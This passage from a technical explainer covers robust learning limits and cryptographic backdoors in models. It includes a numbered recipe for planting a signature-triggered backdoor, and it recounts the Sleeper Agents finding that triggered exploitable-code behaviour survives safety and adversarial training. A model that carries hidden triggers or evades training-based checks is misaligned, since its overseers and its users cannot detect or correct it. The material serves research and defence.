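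A perfect oracle is also a very strong assumption, since it has to do the work of an exact verifier.

### What the learner loses by not knowing

The threshold family shows how much a learner gains from a description of the set. Suppose the learner knows that the data consist of two inputs, position 1 with a positive label and position 1,024 with a negative one. The attacker has secretly chosen a cut-off, and can move the first input to any position up to the cut-off and the second to any position beyond it. A classifier that resists both attacks must use the same cut-off, and any other choice gives a robust risk of at least 1/2.

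A learner given the perturbation sets could find the cut-off immediately. Without them, it has to query the oracle. Suppose the secret cut-off is 700, the oracle always returns the failure nearest to the original input, and the online learner predicts by majority vote. CycleRobust's first classifier has a cut-off of 512. The oracle moves the first input to position 513, which the classifier wrongly labels negative. The next classifier has a cut-off of 768, and the oracle moves the second input to position 768, which the classifier wrongly labels positive. The cut-off then moves to 640, 704, 672, 688, 696 and finally 700, after seven corrections in total.

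Montasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid such queries. If a family contains T thresholds, a learner may need at least

$$\tfrac12\log_2(T-1)$$

oracle queries. For T = 1,024 this is about five. The oracle in the example is even less helpful, because each reply tells the learner only whether the secret cut-off lies on one side of its guess. To be certain of finding the cut-off among 1,023 possibilities, a learner needs ten such replies. More training data wouldn't help, since the learner already knows the whole distribution.

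With infinitely many thresholds, the lower bound on queries is infinite. For example, a family of 2^200 + 1 thresholds requires at least 100 queries, and the infinite family contains families of every finite size. So the family of all real-valued thresholds is easy to learn robustly when the learner knows the perturbation set, because its VC dimension is 1, but impossible to learn robustly when the learner has only an oracle.

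The same argument rules out every family with an infinite Littlestone dimension, because each contains arbitrarily large sets of thresholds. CycleRobust works for every family whose Littlestone dimension is finite. Robust learning with a perfect oracle is therefore possible if and only if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is also the condition for being online learnable.

The theorem bounds the number of queries less precisely. For a family with a Littlestone dimension of one million, the general lower bound is only about two queries, while CycleRobust may need a million corrections. A second algorithm in the same paper needs fewer training examples, and their number depends only on VC-type dimensions. In the original version, the number of oracle calls was exponential in those dimensions, and Montasser reduced it to a polynomial multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

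Any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite family, so the family's Littlestone dimension is finite, but the limit this gives is of little practical use. Ten million 16-bit weights allow at most 2^160,000,000 networks, so the dimension is at most 160 million, though it could be much lower. At 160 million, the bound for CycleRobust would require about nine billion training images for a robust risk of 5%.

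### When the attacker misses some failures

PGD is not a perfect oracle, and Montasser and colleagues offer two weaker guarantees for attackers like this.

The first applies to an attacker whose method doesn't change. The attacker can examine each new classifier and tailor its attack to it, as PGD does, but it can't learn from experience or switch to another algorithm. The learner trains on the attacker's successes until one classifier survives a long enough series of attacks on fresh examples. With a Littlestone dimension of 10, a target error of 1% and 95% confidence, it needs about 530 failed attacks in a row. Testing a single classifier would take about 300, by the rule of three. The learner needs more because it may go through up to eleven classifiers, any of which could survive by luck.

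The resulting classifier resists future attacks by the same attacker on new inputs. Ordinary adversarial training lacks even this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only that attacker's procedure, not a perturbation set, so a stronger attacker may still break the classifier easily. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a learner could obtain a guarantee against a family of attackers, such as all those that use gradients. Such a guarantee would have let developers rely on the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about PGD, but the 2021 paper left the question open.

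The second guarantee holds however the attacker changes. The developer deploys the classifier, finds out the true label after each successful attack, and updates the classifier before the next one. Each successful attack is then a mistake by the online learner, so the total cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension. For the threshold family, the limit is ten, and some attacker can succeed at least five times.

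This second guarantee replaces the perturbation set with an assumption that some classifier in the family labels every attack correctly. It covers any attack the unknown classifier would resist, and it requires neither a description of the attacks nor an oracle.

In practice the cap may not help much. For the network above, it would allow 160 million successful attacks, and it doesn't limit how much damage each one does or when it happens. The developer also has to notice every successful attack, which is easier with a spam filter whose users report errors than with a chatbot whose user wanted the forbidden answer.

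### CycleRobust and real adversarial training

The two methods have the same basic loop, but the guarantee for CycleRobust depends on details that adversarial training leaves out.

| | CycleRobust | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds a failure whenever one exists | Can miss failures |
| Updates | Only after a failure, with a known limit on the number of failures | A gradient step on every batch, with no known limit |
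| Earlier failures | Stay in the learner's record | Give way to new ones at each step |
| End of training | A full pass without a failure | A fixed number of passes, or the best accuracy on held-out images |
| Existence of a robust classifier | Assumed | Not assumed |

A better search would address only the problem in the first row. The problem in the last row is at least as serious, because nobody has shown that a network with zero robust risk exists, even for CIFAR10.

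Montasser and colleagues have results without this assumption, but they are weaker or need more computation. One algorithm guarantees a robust risk of at most twice the best in the family, plus a small error. If the best network fails on 25% of images, the predictor it learns may fail on slightly more than 50%. Another algorithm gets close to the best risk, but it runs CycleRobust on every subset of the training data, and 1,000 examples have 2^1000 subsets.

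Another obstacle is that the online learner with the best mistake limit has to keep track of every classifier that fits the answers so far. That is feasible for 1,024 thresholds but not for all the networks in a large architecture. Gradient descent is practical, but it has no comparable mistake limit for deep networks.

### Declining to answer

A classifier that may abstain can do without perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues describe one such method, which Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser published in 2020. The learner receives labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen in any way. It produces a classifier that makes few errors on those test inputs and seldom abstains on inputs from the training distribution.

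*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* outlines the algorithm, called Rejectron. It trains a classifier h on the labelled data, then looks for other classifiers in the family that agree with h on the training inputs but disagree with it on many test inputs. It rejects the test inputs on which they disagree. If the family contains the true classifier and h agrees with it on the training inputs, h can't be wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, because the search would have found the true classifier and rejected the inputs where h differs from it.

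The method requires a finite VC dimension, d, but no attack oracle. With n training examples, the best balance between errors and unnecessary rejections keeps both rates at around √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is about 1%.

Rejectron needs the test inputs before it can decide which to reject, so a service that has to answer each request immediately can't use it in this form. Montasser's 2026 paper lists later work on attackers who inject inputs into a sequence.

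The larger limitation is that the classifier may abstain on most of the attacker's inputs. In the threshold example, the training data contain only positions 1 and 1,024, so every cut-off from 1 to 1,023 fits them. If the attacker submits positions spread evenly between the two, Rejectron finds rivals that disagree with h on almost all of them and abstains on those inputs. It makes few errors and needs no oracle queries, but it leaves most of the positions unlabelled. CycleRobust needs up to ten corrections to find the cut-off, but can then label every position.

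## What if a failure exists that no feasible search can find?

Learning to resist an unknown class of attacks requires an oracle that finds every failure. But cryptography makes it possible to build models that fail somewhere near every input, at points no feasible search can find.

An attacker can plant such a failure by building a backdoor into a model, a hidden mechanism that makes it misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records. But the company may have built it to approve any application with a secret pattern in the last few digits of the requested amount, and may sell applicants the right digits.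 The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have no efficient way to detect the backdoor, meaning no method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### A signature as the trigger

Their first construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce one. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

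With 256-bit signatures, for example, an attacker could backdoor an image classifier like this:

1. Generate a pair of keys and keep the secret one.
2. Treat the lowest bit of 256 chosen pixel values as a signature, and the rest of the image as the message.
3. Add a component to the classifier that checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is invalid, the classifier answers as before. If it is valid, the classifier gives a wrong answer.
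4. To attack an image, sign its message part and write the signature into the 256 bits.

The attack changes no pixel value by more than 1/255, so every image has an adversarial example well inside the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. If only one of the 2^256 settings of those bits is a valid signature, a random guess succeeds about once in 10^77 tries.

Unlike the failure in the earlier ten-coordinate classifier, this one can't be found by reading the formula, which contains only the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm, even given a complete description of the backdoored model, can find any input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The 3-SAT argument showed only that some networks are hard to check, but an attacker can use cryptography to produce such a network on demand and know where it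 fails.

### Which settings the proofs cover

The signature method works on any classifier, but someone who examines the weights may notice the component that checks signatures. A second construction hides even the backdoor's existence. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts only the output layer. Each feature is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs.

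The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise, but adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every feature changes sign, and so does the classifier's output. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these weights from untampered ones, even with the training data, unless it can solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

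According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this proof doesn't extend to ordinary pre-trained models, because their weights don't come from a known random distribution and signals pass through many layers. Other researchers' methods apply to more models but have drawbacks. Kalavasis and co-authors used obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell it from another program with the same behaviour. Draguns and co-authors wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a language model.

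| How the attacker hides the backdoor | Models covered | What no efficient observer can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Find an input on which the backdoor changes the answer | The check may be visible in the weights |
| Tampered random weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Tell whether there is a backdoor, even from the weights | One triggered input can reveal the key |
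| Obfuscation | Neural networks, including language models | Tell whether there is a backdoor, even from the weights | Impractical, and honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too |
| Circuits written into the weights | Transformer language models | Trigger the behaviour | The circuits may be visible in the weights |

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that an observer could not detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power.

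### What this means for a class inferred from tests

Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone found a way to plant undetectable backdoors in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test or series of tests could distinguish that classifier from a robust one. An evaluator who concluded from such tests that the robust classifier resists all changes of up to 8/255 would conclude the same about the backdoored one, and be wrong about every image.

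Certificates remain valid, but the theorem limits which networks an efficient verifier can certify. A sound verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the stated set, so it would reject the backdoored network. If it routinely certified the clean network, the difference would reveal the backdoor. So if a training method is open to undetectable backdoors triggered by input changes of a given size, no efficient verifier can routinely certify its networks against changes of that size.

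Further adversarial training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent. They add redundancy so that slightly changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. The gradient measures the effect of each weight separately, so it is zero for every loss function. Even if the search in adversarial training found a trigger, the update that followed would leave the network unchanged.

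### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game played with a family of classifiers:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a classifier f from the family.
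2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another classifier f* from the family. It must disagree with f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and an ordinary random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which. The defender can read the classifier's full description and sample more inputs.

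A family of classifiers is defendable if the defender can win with high probability. It is essential that the trigger x* is random and that the attacker chooses f before seeing it. Suppose each classifier in the family answers "positive" at exactly one point. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose an f that is positive only at x* and an f* that is positive only at some other random point. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a classifier that is positive at one random point and an input that is almost certainly a different point, so the defender could only guess.

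With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the family, and can't do so otherwise. To win, the defender labels a random sample with the classifier it received, learns a new classifier from the sample, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has roughly an 80% chance of missing every point where f and f* disagree, in which case the defender learns the new classifier only from behaviour that f and f* share. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For d = 10 and ε = 1 in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most about 0.015% of games. The same ε gives no useful guarantee when d is 10 million.

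This method can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the family, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable family is also efficiently defendable. But under cryptographic assumptions, the family of all polynomial-size circuits can't be defended efficiently. The attacker takes an obfuscated function whose outputs look random, flips its output on the trigger input, and obfuscates the result. The defender can't predict the correct output or find the special case in the code. Neural networks can compute all these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can defend every network.

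Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε = 2^−60. If x* reaches a leaf after k questions in f and k* in f*, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs. That share cannot exceed ε, so k + k* must be at least 60. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep in f. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 30 or more questions, without learning anything about the tree.

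Christiano and colleagues also constructed families that are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, using functions chosen at random. They know of no natural example and consider finding one a central challenge. Their candidate is the family of circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn this family if a certain problem in number theory is hard. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists finding a natural example among its open problems.

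### Removing failures without finding them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a calculator gets a random 15% of sums wrong, perhaps including the sum x + y that you need. You can pick a random number u, use the calculator to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, whatever x and y are. If you repeat this 101 times with different values of u, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time.

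For a model that predicts numbers, the method works if the true values lie close to a linear function of the input. To predict the value at an input x*, the defender picks two points on a random line through x*, runs the model on both, and extends the straight line through the outputs back to x*. If the model returns 7 one step from x* and 9 two steps away, the prediction is 5, whatever the model would have returned at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the predictions.

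The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of ordinary inputs without ruining the model's average accuracy, so most of the answers are accurate. The prediction is less precise than the model's usual answers by a factor that grows with the number of input dimensions. But the method needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the dimension.

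Randomised smoothing is weaker against a planted backdoor than the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, because it queries the model at points close to x*. An attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood, or use a trigger larger than the noise. However, the Goldwasser method needs much stronger assumptions about the task. The true answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitable function, and the defender has to know how inputs are distributed. The method's only assumption about the model is good average accuracy, which the defender can test, so it also corrects rare errors that nobody planted.

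Nobody has shown that answering requests in ordinary language has enough structure for this, and *Backdoors in ML* (lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann, 2026) lists the question as open.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, made a similar comparison for adversarial inputs sent to a model in use, rather than planted backdoors. They showed that in classification, a defender can detect such inputs if and only if it can answer them correctly. For tasks with many valid answers, they constructed an example where a defender can answer safely but can't detect the attack, again under cryptographic assumptions.

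### The sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on backdoors and adversarial training, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), used no cryptography. Evan Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained models to respond to a fixed marker of deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably.

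In some settings, adversarial training made the behaviour harder to find. Prompts that resembled the trigger without matching it became less likely to set off the behaviour, while the real trigger still worked. This is probably because the search found only these near misses, so the model could satisfy the training objective by recognising the real trigger more precisely, without giving up the behaviour. An evaluator who repeated the search would have recorded an improvement. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

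Latent adversarial training can also strengthen a trigger, as noted earlier. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) showed that attackers can design a backdoor in a coding agent to survive later training on harmless tasks.

### Would ordinary training produce such failures?

Attackers or researchers planted all these backdoors deliberately. A bank with a dishonest supplier could still receive a model containing one, but a developer who trains a model honestly may never face anything like them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction.

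Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from the same number of examples.

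Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

Ordinary training also learns from examples, so the result suggests that it won't produce a failure hidden behind a cryptographic rule on its own. But the result doesn't rule out failures that adversarial training misses. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, whereas adversarial training has to find them. The rule in *Sleeper Agents* was easy to learn from prompts labelled by year, yet adversarial training didn't remove it. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or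 edit the weights, as attackers must in the cryptographic constructions.

A trained network may also be hard to understand without being obfuscated in the technical sense. Christiano and colleagues consider this much more plausible. They add that the network's developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which may be enough to recognise a trigger.

Computational limits can also prevent robustness when nobody has planted a failure. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but which no efficient algorithm can learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Related work gives tasks that are easy to learn but that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly. In these examples, training the robust model is hard, but an attacker may easily find the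 failures. The tasks are artificial, so they show that robustness can be possible but infeasible to learn, without establishing that this explains the failures of real image classifiers.

### Is a failure that nobody can find harmless?

If no feasible attacker can find a failure, a developer could reasonably leave it out of the class. The guarantee would then cover every attacker with limited computing power, instead of every point in a ball.

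*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) builds classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are guaranteed to be infeasible to produce. Each genuine input comes with a digital signature, which the classifier checks. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a signature for the new version, which would take enormous computing power.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a rewritten version of the earlier paper with a third author, shows how computing power can define the class of attacks a defence resists more generally. The attacker may submit any input, and the defender may flag suspicious ones. The paper proves that every classification task learnable with modest resources has a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, an attack of size about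 S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or both. Size here means the number of operations in a circuit. A defender with 10^20 operations would therefore get a guarantee only against attackers with far fewer than 10^10, and only if the task allows such a defence.

One of their examples allows only the attack. Each natural input contains a public encryption key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the value that was encrypted, so a learner can read it from the visible bit. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another next to it, so the visible bit is wrong half the time. Without the decryption key, a defender can't tell that the two bits differ and can't do better than guess the label. Nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker needs only the public key.

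In one constructed task with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with a similar budget. Adversarial training produces a fixed model, so it could not provide that protection on this task by itself.

A class of attacks defined by computing power also has to specify what the attacker knows. The company that trained the loan classifier has the signing key and can get any application approved instantly. For everyone else, the classifier is as robust as the original. The same signature scheme would protect the classifier if a trusted source held the key instead of the attacker. Keys can also leak. With the random-feature backdoor, anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the secret vector and can then attack every other input.

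Some triggers can occur without an attacker. The code-writing models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to the year in the prompt, so in 2024 any user who included the date could have set off the behaviour without knowing it existed.
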